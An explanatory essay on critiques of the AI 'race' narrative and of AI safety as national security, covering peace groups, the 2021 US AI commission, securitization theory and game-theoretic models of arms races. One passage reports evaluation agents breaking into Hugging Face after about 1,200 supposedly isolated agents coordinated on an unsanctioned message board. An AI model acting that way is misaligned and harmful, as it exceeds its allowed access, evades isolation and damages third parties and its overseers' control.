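# Anti-militarist critiques of the AI race narrative and of AI safety as national security

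## Who the critics are and what they object to

Governments often describe AI development as a contest between countries, above all the United States and China. Some have also involved defence and intelligence agencies in AI safety work. Feminist peace groups, arms-control scholars and AI-policy researchers object to both.

The critics object first to the race narrative, the claim that states or companies are in a contest for AI supremacy that one side will win. They argue that it makes military AI look unavoidable and hides the option of slowing down. They also object to treating AI safety as national security, which they say narrows "safety" to the dangers that worry defence officials and leaves out the harm that armed forces do with AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in the United States, connects the two objections. In the institute's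 *The A.I. Cold War*, she contends that the race with China now serves to boost the technology industry and to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications".

### Three organisations

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), founded in 1915, is a membership organisation with national sections from Cameroon to Germany. It opposes war as such. It also opposes militarism, the view that military strength is the main source of security, and the spending and institutions based on that view. Ray Acheson directs its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. In *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond*, Acheson (2025) bases the group's position on AI on its opposition to war and to the patriarchal, racist and colonial relations of power that it finds built into the technology. WILPF wants a worldwide ban on all military use of AI and on its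 use by police. Acheson considers regulation too weak to counter the profits and power at stake.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, unrelated to the Red Cross committee, the ICRC) is a small body of experts founded in Sheffield in September 2009 by Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) called for talks on an arms-control regime for military robots. It proposed a ban on armed autonomous systems and on nuclear-armed unmanned systems, but only limits on the range and weapons of systems that a person still controls. This would leave some armed drones legal, whereas WILPF would abolish them all. In keeping with this arms-control approach, ICRAC's members include academics, activists and legal advisers, among them a scholar at the German armed forces' university in Munich.

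ICRAC has since moved closer to prohibition on at least one use of AI, which is AI-enabled targeting. This means software that proposes or ranks people and objects to attack, whether or not a human approves the strike. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), ICRAC argues that armed forces must not use AI for such targeting to the extent that it proves contrary to international law. ICRAC and WILPF both belong to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that dates from 2012 and seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. In its own *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the coalition reports more than 270 member organisations working in 70 countries.

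Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI (NYU Tandon, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*). It has been independent since mid-2022, relies on foundation grants and takes no money from companies. Unlike WILPF, it has staff and fellows rather than members. Its stated targets are commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in very few firms and the lack of public accountability; disarmament is not among its stated aims. It approaches military AI through the companies that sell it. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) attacks a "common sense" in which AI's present course appears inevitable, and essential to American prosperity and global dominance.

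Other groups make overlapping arguments. For example, the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) built its briefing on military AI around Israel's targeting in Gaza.

### Computer scientists against the arms race

Some of these arguments are more than forty years old. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started an internal mailing list for colleagues who feared nuclear war. Computer scientists from Stanford joined them, and in 1982 the group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist doing her doctoral research at the Xerox centre, was among the organisers.

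CPSR opposed two American programmes of 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was meant to provide an automatic shield against Soviet missiles. The Strategic Computing Initiative funded AI research for military applications: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing a naval battle group. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, the group's members argued as professionals that the software for a missile shield would be too large and complex to trust, and that nobody could test it before it had to work. They said little about whether nuclear strategy was just. In 1984 Suchman, Severo Ornstein and Brian Cantwell Smith extended the argument to AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that AI systems could behave inappropriately in situations their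 designers had not foreseen, so nobody should use them for decisions where a mistake might be devastating.

CPSR's members disagreed about this strategy from the start. Suchman led internal discussions about whether to argue that militarised computing was wrong or that it would not work. Smith wanted to make the technical case, which gave the group an authority that other peace organisations lacked but also tied it to one set of machines and one war. Membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and had fallen to 1,800 by 1995. A $275,000 grant from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new civil-liberties group, rescued CPSR's finances in 1990 and shifted its attention towards online rights. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025) gives 2013 as the year CPSR dissolved.

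CPSR is connected to today's critics mainly through Suchman and a set of shared arguments. She endorsed a 2010 statement from an experts' workshop in Berlin that called for a ban on armed autonomous robots, and became a vice-chair of ICRAC. She also sat on the advisory board of the AI Now Institute, for which she wrote a 2021 critique of the premises behind a US commission's report on AI and national security. AI Now later listed her as its faculty advisor, though she is not on its current staff list. WILPF was founded 66 years before CPSR and does not derive from it.

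CPSR no longer exists, but its kind of protest continues. In June 2026 a German association of computer professionals for peace signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which demands a halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Dozens of employees of Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also signed as individuals.

It still matters whether critics object that a system is wrong or that it will not work, because making the system reliable would answer only the second objection. Critics who believe no machine should decide to kill someone would still object. Suchman's later work falls somewhere between these positions. She doubts that more data can ever settle who is a combatant, because "combatant" is not a stable category in the way that "cat" is.

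### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Much of what the critics describe fits securitization, a theory from international relations that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They study security as something people do with words. A speaker with some authority declares that a thing which must survive, usually the nation, faces a threat to its existence. This declaration is an attempt, called a "securitizing move", and it succeeds if an audience whose consent matters accepts it. Acceptance licenses measures that the ordinary rules of politics would have blocked, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal checks.

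In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". The Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, cites this as an example of the belief among national security elites that an AI arms race is under way and must be won. Hegseth is the speaker, defeat in that race is the threat, and the audience is Congress, which controls the money, and, indirectly, the voters. Securitization is complete if they accept the claim and therefore let the armed forces field AI without the testing they would otherwise demand. If Congress instead asks for evidence and sends the plan through the usual hearings, Hegseth's securitizing move has failed.

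Desecuritizing an issue means taking it out of this emergency mode and returning it to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it, weigh its drawbacks and say no. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally prefer that outcome. Suchman does too, and makes the same point without the theory's vocabulary. She told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that talk of an arms race turns investment from a choice into a necessity and puts the question of how to de-escalate "outside the frame".

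Securitization theory describes how a claim about a threat works but leaves open whether the threat is real. A government can securitize a real invasion, for example. Critics who call the race narrative a securitizing move therefore still have to show that the danger is exaggerated or that the measures taken against it would make it worse.

A large military budget doesn't necessarily qualify either, since legislatures vote on such budgets every year as part of ordinary politics. A charge made by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, fits better. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of a "purported" race with China serves to justify abandoning long-tested methods of risk analysis and thresholds for acceptable risk. They point out that the United States developed those methods and thresholds while trying to stay ahead of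 the Soviet Union in the nuclear arms race. If that history is right, a race does not by itself require a country to give up its safety limits.

### What "safety" means

People on all sides of this debate say they want AI to be safe, and they mean at least five different things by it.

Engineers in aviation or nuclear power use "safety" to mean preventing accidents. A system should not fail in ways that hurt people, and its makers should be able to show this before anyone relies on it. Khlaaf uses the word in this sense. Civil-rights and feminist groups more often mean protection from discrimination and surveillance, for instance from face recognition that works badly on darker skin or software that marks out migrants for deportation. A third meaning is preventing misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Many AI researchers mean keeping control of AI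 systems, so that a capable model does not pursue aims nobody gave it or evade the people supervising it. Defence and intelligence officials can mean protecting the state from its rivals and from attacks on its own systems.

The same software can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a targeting program does exactly what its operators intend. It has had no accident, no one has lost control of it, and the state that owns it may feel safer. It is plainly a danger to a family under surveillance in the area where it picks targets. Whether its use counts as misuse depends on whether evaluators are willing to regard an army as a possible misuser, and much of the dispute over safety as national security is about that question.

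The critics have their own preferred meaning, which can lead them to play down the others. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khlaaf told Bloomberg, in remarks AI Now Institute reproduces, that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before they reached the company's data. She had earlier told NBC News, according to AI Now Institute, that the problem was a task with poor parameters, not an AI acting without human control. But METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but this looks like a failure of control as well as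 security.

### Who argues what

The peace groups write mostly about weapons, targeting and profit. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, adds bias, privacy and environmental damage, while ICRAC's submission of the same month keeps to targeting. Neither document criticises the defence ties of the government institutes that test advanced AI models, and neither does the 2026 statement on AI in warfare. Acheson mentions the American institute only to regret that the government had told the institute's research partners to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, which suggests that WILPF thought the institute's earlier agenda worth keeping. Criticism of the institutes' turn towards national security comes mainly from AI-policy researchers.

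That division of labour has exceptions. WILPF criticises the race narrative directly. *Promoting Peace Means Moving Money Away From AI* (Varella, 2025) notes that the United States justifies its military AI by pointing to China, while China and Russia point to American and NATO spending. Each side's purchases thus give the other a reason to buy. The peace groups have also begun to dispute the AI companies' safety measures. WILPF was one of 137 organisations behind the statement that Access Now published, whose signatories deny that a "human in the loop" or "supposedly hardcoded guardrails" can at present prevent the harm of AI-accelerated targeting. AI Now and ICRAC did not sign, although ICRAC's vice-chair, Elke Schwarz, signed as an individual.

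The critics also differ on whether there is a race at all. Varella thinks it "very clear" that an AI arms race already exists, and objects to what it costs and who profits. Khlaaf and West call it "purported". Suchman thinks that talk about arms races, and the investment it attracts, brings them into being. These positions are partly compatible, since a story about a race can start a real one, but they call for different remedies. Exposing the race might be enough if it is mainly a sales pitch, but if governments are already arming against each other, they will need an agreement to stop and a way to check that the others keep it.

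AI Now and WILPF differ even more on national security itself. Khlaaf and West argue that abandoning tested safety standards harms US security as well as safety, which a defence official could accept without giving up any weapons. Acheson wants governments to stop using AI for military purposes altogether.

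## The 2021 US commission on AI and the making of a race

Suchman's 2021 critique for the AI Now Institute was about the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in the defence authorisation act of August 2018 to advise it and the president. The commission's members presented AI as a contest with China that the United States could lose and had to win. They approved their final report on 1 March 2021, and the commission closed that October.

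Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Andrew Moore of Google Cloud; and Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. Most of the rest came from research institutes, universities or earlier government jobs. According to NSCAI's published membership list, congressional committees appointed twelve of the fifteen members, the Defense Department two and the Commerce Department one.

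Congress also set the commission's task, which NSCAI's *Preface* describes as recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. Congress had already decided that the country needed more AI for defence, and it left the commission to work out how to get it. Ethics was one of nine subjects on the commission's list.

The commission met in private for its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued it in September 2019. The federal judge in that case ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer freedom-of-information requests, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public.

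### What the commission asked for

NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* starts from the convictions that AI is "world altering" and will give enormous power to the companies and countries that harness it, and that China could overtake the United States as the AI leader within a decade.

The commission concluded that the government had to reorganise itself and spend far more. It wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It proposed a new White House council under the vice president to direct the competition, and an academy to train technologists for government. It also called for investment at home and tighter export controls to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*,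 Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow.

The commission also asked for some safeguards, including risk assessments for government AI and an independent auditor. EPIC welcomed these but objected that the commission had proposed no binding limit on any use of AI.

The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* reported that the national press hardly noticed the commission's report, while senior officials of both parties admired it. *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, says the Senate's version of the next defence bill included an extra $75 million to carry out the recommendations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the commission's influence to the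 chip export controls that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022. Citing reporting by WIRED, it attributes much of the work on those controls to a small circle that included Jason Matheny, one of the fifteen commissioners. Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which one of Schmidt's funds pays for.

Congress was a receptive audience, but it responded through the annual defence bill, which is ordinary politics and not securitization.

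### Suchman's six premises

Suchman objected that the commission had not argued for its most basic assumptions. She counted six and went through them with Hendrix in April 2021.

The commission assumed that security comes from military dominance, which now depends on dominance in AI. Suchman replied that the United States already spent as much on defence as the next ten countries together and had about 800 bases around the world, so it was odd to describe it as vulnerable. She also suspected that American dominance creates some of the hostility it is meant to guard against. Schmidt did not dispute that the country was ahead. At the meeting where the members approved the report, he said he worried that "we are ahead but that they are catching up", as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported.

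Total spending doesn't settle this, because a country can outspend everyone and still have a serious weak point. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. That is a real danger, and 800 bases do not remove it. But it supports building chip factories elsewhere, and Suchman found no further argument for why the country should also seek dominance in AI.

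She also disputed that the commission was independent. Five of its fifteen members had run or worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, all of which stood to gain from government spending on AI. Others came from defence and intelligence agencies, or from universities with large Pentagon grants. Schmidt had called the commissioners "a representative team of America". Asked about bias, Horvitz told Defense One that the commission had consulted academics and civil society, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector.

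Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and EPIC notes that the government withheld all of it. In December 2022, Warren asked the Pentagon about press reports that he had used his advisory posts to further his own interests. He and his partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that he had pursued personal and business ties with China's AI industry while warning Washington about it.

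These interests are a good reason to check the commission's reasoning, but they don't make its conclusions false. They may also matter less than they seem to. Congress had told the commission to find ways of advancing AI for defence, and a disinterested panel with the same instructions would probably also have asked for more money.

Third, Suchman criticized the idea that AI is a coherent thing that a country can lead in. She called "AI" largely a marketing term for increasingly sophisticated data analysis. She recalled that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, had struggled to define it for reporters and had fallen back on Netflix and Amazon recommendations. We can learn little about war from success at recommending films, because a bad recommendation harms nobody.

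The commission nominally agreed with some of this, calling AI a "field of fields" and denying that it was a single breakthrough. Yet it also wrote of "AI supremacy" and "first-mover advantages", phrases that make little sense unless somebody can measure who is ahead. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that there are so many possible measures, from research spending to business adoption, that choosing among them carefully can support any story, though on balance it sees a US lead. Suchman's account of the technology is now dated, because developers can adapt a single foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose system behind chatbots, to write software, read images or summarise intelligence. AI is a more unified technology than it was in 2021, and a lead in it would be worth more.

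Suchman regarded the arms race with China as a self-serving premise and complained that it makes investment look compulsory. She said talk of arms races has always served the people who develop and sell weapons.

She also noticed that the commission treated evidence of AI's failures as a reason to invest more, this time in making the systems reliable, rather than to slow down. She describes its position accurately. In its executive summary, the commission warns that leaders will not adopt AI and Congress will not fund it if it "routinely" fails to work as designed, and recommends research to fix that.

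Whether more research would help depends on why civilians are harmed. The commission cited a study which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. It inferred that more accurate recognition software could make war more humane. Suchman thought that people who argue this way confuse hitting a target precisely with choosing the right one. She said that only around 2% of the people killed in remote counter-terrorism operations were known militants, but gave no source. Both may have a point. Better image recognition might stop a soldier from mistaking a tool for a rifle, but it would not help an analyst who sees a man clearly and is wrong about whose side he is on.

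The last premise Suchman disputed was that autonomous weapons are inevitable. She called them a matter of political will, noted that about 30 countries already supported a ban, and thought the commission's argument from the speed of war was circular. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues against a ban on the grounds that states had failed to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and that nobody could verify compliance without reading the code inside other countries' weapons, which those countries would never allow. It adds that Russia and China would probably sign a treaty and then cheat, so it would constrain only the states that keep their word.

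Those are claims about obstacles, so "inevitable" is too strong. The commission recommended research into verification and left open the possibility of limits on particular technologies once someone could verify compliance. Suchman is right that difficulty is no excuse for giving up, but she did not say in the interview how a ban would deal with cheating, which its supporters need to explain.

### How talk could start a race

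Suchman's boldest claim is that talk of arms races brings them about. For example, an American official warns that China is racing ahead, and Congress pays for more military AI. Chinese planners see the new programmes and pay for more of their own, which makes the official's warning true even if it was wrong at first.

This is a version of what political scientists call the security dilemma. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) uses Robert Jervis's definition, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The other states respond, and everyone can end up worse off.

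A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when talk alone could start a race. Two states each choose whether to hold back from building military AI or to race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone gets nothing. The decision therefore depends on the probability *p* that the state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3.

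Suppose the state begins 80% confident that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. Then a commission and a few alarming speeches lower its confidence to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races, even though the rival hasn't done anything. Once the rival sees this, its best reply is to race too, as the speeches warned it would, since 2 is better than 0. Each state ends up with 2 when it could have had 4.

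The result depends on the payoffs, however. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a lone AI power could dictate terms to everybody else, the expected value of racing would be 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. The state would then race even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't, so neither talk about the rival's intentions nor reassurance would change its decision.

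Suchman's claim thus holds only for states that prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, and only if their confidence that the rival will hold back is near the tipping point. A drop from 95% to 75% would not have changed the decision. The claim also does not settle whether the speeches were accurate. If the rival was only 60% likely to hold back, racing was a reasonable response to good information, even if the outcome was bad.

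Talk can also do damage by exaggerating the prize. Telling a government that whoever gets to advanced AI first will dominate for good amounts to telling it that racing alone has a payoff of 5. This may be worse than telling it that the rival is untrustworthy. Credible promises can rebuild trust as long as the payoff is 3. At 5, promises are useless, and the two states would need something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections backed by a penalty. A penalty that lowered a lone racer's payoff by 2 would bring it back to 3, so trust would matter again.

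The commission itself used the reassurance argument about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans would ever authorise a nuclear launch. Nobody could verify such declarations, but the commission thought they could still help, because a country that trusted the others not to automate their launch systems would have less reason to automate its own. It wrongly called this "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting even if it fully trusts the other, as in the version where racing alone scores 5. The commission was describing an assurance game, or stag hunt, like the one in the table.

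On autonomous weapons, by contrast, the commission expected promises from Russia and China to be "empty". There may be a good reason for this difference, since hardly any state would want to be the only one with an automatic nuclear trigger, whereas being the only one with effective autonomous weapons could help it win battles. But then the commission and Suchman disagree about how much an advantage in such weapons is worth, and the commission would have to show that it outweighs the benefits of mutual restraint.

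Her argument is awkward for some of her allies. In 2015 prominent AI researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons, warning that a global AI arms race would become "virtually inevitable" if any major power pressed ahead. Scharre observes that critics of military AI have since used the phrase as freely as its supporters. If talk of a race makes governments trust each other less, it should do so whether the speaker is a supporter of military AI or a critic such as WILPF's Varella.

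### Is there a race?

Scharre says there is no AI arms race. He argues that AI is not a weapon and that it resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine, which countries adopted for many purposes. He also applies a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rival states at the same time. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, compared with more than 10%, and sometimes 20 or 25%, in an arms race. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed force is better at using the technology.

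The budget share shows that AI was a small part of the defence budget in 2020, but Wallace's test is about growth, and a small item can grow quickly. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before inflation. (Those totals are smaller than Scharre's $5 billion, so the two sources must be counting different things.) These requests do not prove there is an arms race, because Wallace's threshold applies to military spending as a whole and requires a rival whose spending is also growing. They do suggest that the 2020 budget share cannot rule one out.

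Scharre's conclusion also gives Suchman little support, because although he rejects the label, he believes that armed forces are competing over AI and that the competition is dangerous. Several other critics of the race narrative hold much the same position. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of the rhetoric separately from those of an actual race, but accepted that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy" by companies and states. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, singled out the commission for its talk of a race and recommended a mixture of competition and cooperation with China. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) goes further, holding that in practice a race "has long since established itself", though it deplores the race and calls for global cooperation instead.

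More recent critics have examined China's aims. A race needs at least two competitors who want to win, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Transformer reports that American officials tend to assume China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. Its main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Scharre does. The government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which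 a large state-led AGI project would require.

This is good evidence against a state-run Chinese sprint to AGI, but not much evidence about weapons. A government can want better drones without any interest in superintelligence, and the commission gave examples of military AI already in development or use. A Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, was advertising its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Russia had sent unmanned ground vehicles with limited autonomy into combat in Syria, where they performed badly. Military programmes have since multiplied well beyond the three big powers. Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in military and dual-use AI is accelerating worldwide, and that geopolitical tension and fear of depending on foreign technology are pushing more countries to build their own.

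Defenders of the commission can therefore reply that rival programmes exist whatever anyone calls them, and on military AI they are right. Suchman could concede this and lose only part of her case, because her claim was about causes. The Chatham House findings are consistent with that claim, because countries that arm out of fear of one another's technology are doing what the security dilemma predicts. Evidence that they would have armed just as quickly without talk of a race would damage her case.

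### What the race narrative does

The history partly supports her. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, after China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The fears were therefore a response to a Chinese government plan, not to an American sales campaign. But that same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

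Companies and politicians have invoked the race most openly to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments to the Trump administration on the forthcoming AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern a "Regulation Sacrifice". It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style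 regulations".

It is harder to say how much the argument achieved. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. The Pentagon's AI budget requests more than doubled while companies were warning about China, and Palantir and Scale AI, which had lobbied for the increase, won large defence contracts in the same period. But military interest in AI was also growing for other reasons, and no one can tell from the budget figures how much of the increase came from the warnings and how much from better technology.

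There is firmer evidence that officials believed what they were hearing. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior advisers brought up China in every background conversation about AI. They had other concerns, such as ethics and lost jobs, but in private they said bluntly that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. This matters more to Suchman's argument than any speech in Congress, because a slogan can't change what a government expects of its rival if nobody in that government believes it.

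Critics also charge that racing makes people careless. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that both the narrative and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Scharre thinks armed forces might field AI before they have finished testing it, and cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, as a precedent. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The case is therefore evidence that rushed testing can be deadly, but it doesn't show that talk of a race causes the rush. It also suggests that there would still be many other reasons to skip tests if the race narrative were abandoned.

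By 2026 this worry had spread far beyond the peace movement. That June the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays opposing the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest. Contributors included the military historian Lawrence Freedman and Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

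Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that this first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a small piece of evidence, a single remark reported secondhand, but the people arguing for guardrails were the ones most likely to persuade Beijing to hold back.

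## The claim that democracies must win the AI race

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI want the United States to win the race. They think only a country far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful, and that an authoritarian government would do worse things with the technology than a democratic one. They expect China to start sprinting towards AGI once it sees what AGI can do, so the fact that it isn't sprinting today doesn't answer their argument.

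### A lead as a margin for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He begins with military power, arguing that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of weapons progress into less than a decade. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even allow a country to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

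The safety argument is that a large lead gives a country time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may need to pause at some critical point, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control systems smarter than themselves. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. Since he thinks a few months could decide the outcome, he expects the country with the smaller lead to keep racing instead of pausing.

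Aschenbrenner fears an authoritarian winner partly because its rule could become permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but he argues that robots would obey in their place and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He trusts democracy because it can correct its mistakes, and he doesn't claim that Western values are correct or that he knows what the Chinese government would do with such power.

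Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a secret crash programme might win outright in a few months. This matches the version of the previous section's game in which racing alone scores 5 and promises are useless. He would therefore secure victory first and negotiate afterwards. Once China knew it would lose, the United States would offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Meanwhile, he thinks American AI companies are obliged to help their country's armed forces and spy agencies.

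Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed a milder strategy, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to countries that joined them. He worked out the details in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would build AI-powered drones and cyberdefences together, share intelligence, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Anthropic wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race.

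The Trump administration took up the goal but not the safety argument. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". At the start, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration expects whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits", as quoted by Asia Times. (The official online summary, *AI Action Plan*, has "security" in place of "military".) The plan includes research on controlling AI and testing duties for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it gives no circumstances in which the country should slow down. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted a lead partly so that his country could use some of it to proceed more cautiously.

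### Would the leader slow down?

A lead gives the leader time to be cautious, but the leader still has to choose to use it. If Aschenbrenner is right that months matter, delaying for six months means giving up six months of military advantage. He expects a government that raced because it feared losing to stop when it sees the risk of an accident. It might, if the danger were obvious by then, since it could also lose everything by losing control of its own AI. But in a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Futurism quotes, Amodei conceded that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

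A country's lead is also different from a company's. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China, but four American companies are within two months of one another. None of them could pause development for six months without falling behind the others, even if the country stayed well ahead of China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this predicament in July. In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree on a common framework for pacing, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei (2026) made a similar proposal that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

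OpenAI paused its own model training in 2026. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause. So a leading developer will sometimes slow down, but an accident caused this pause, and nothing suggests that the size of the American lead had much to do with it.

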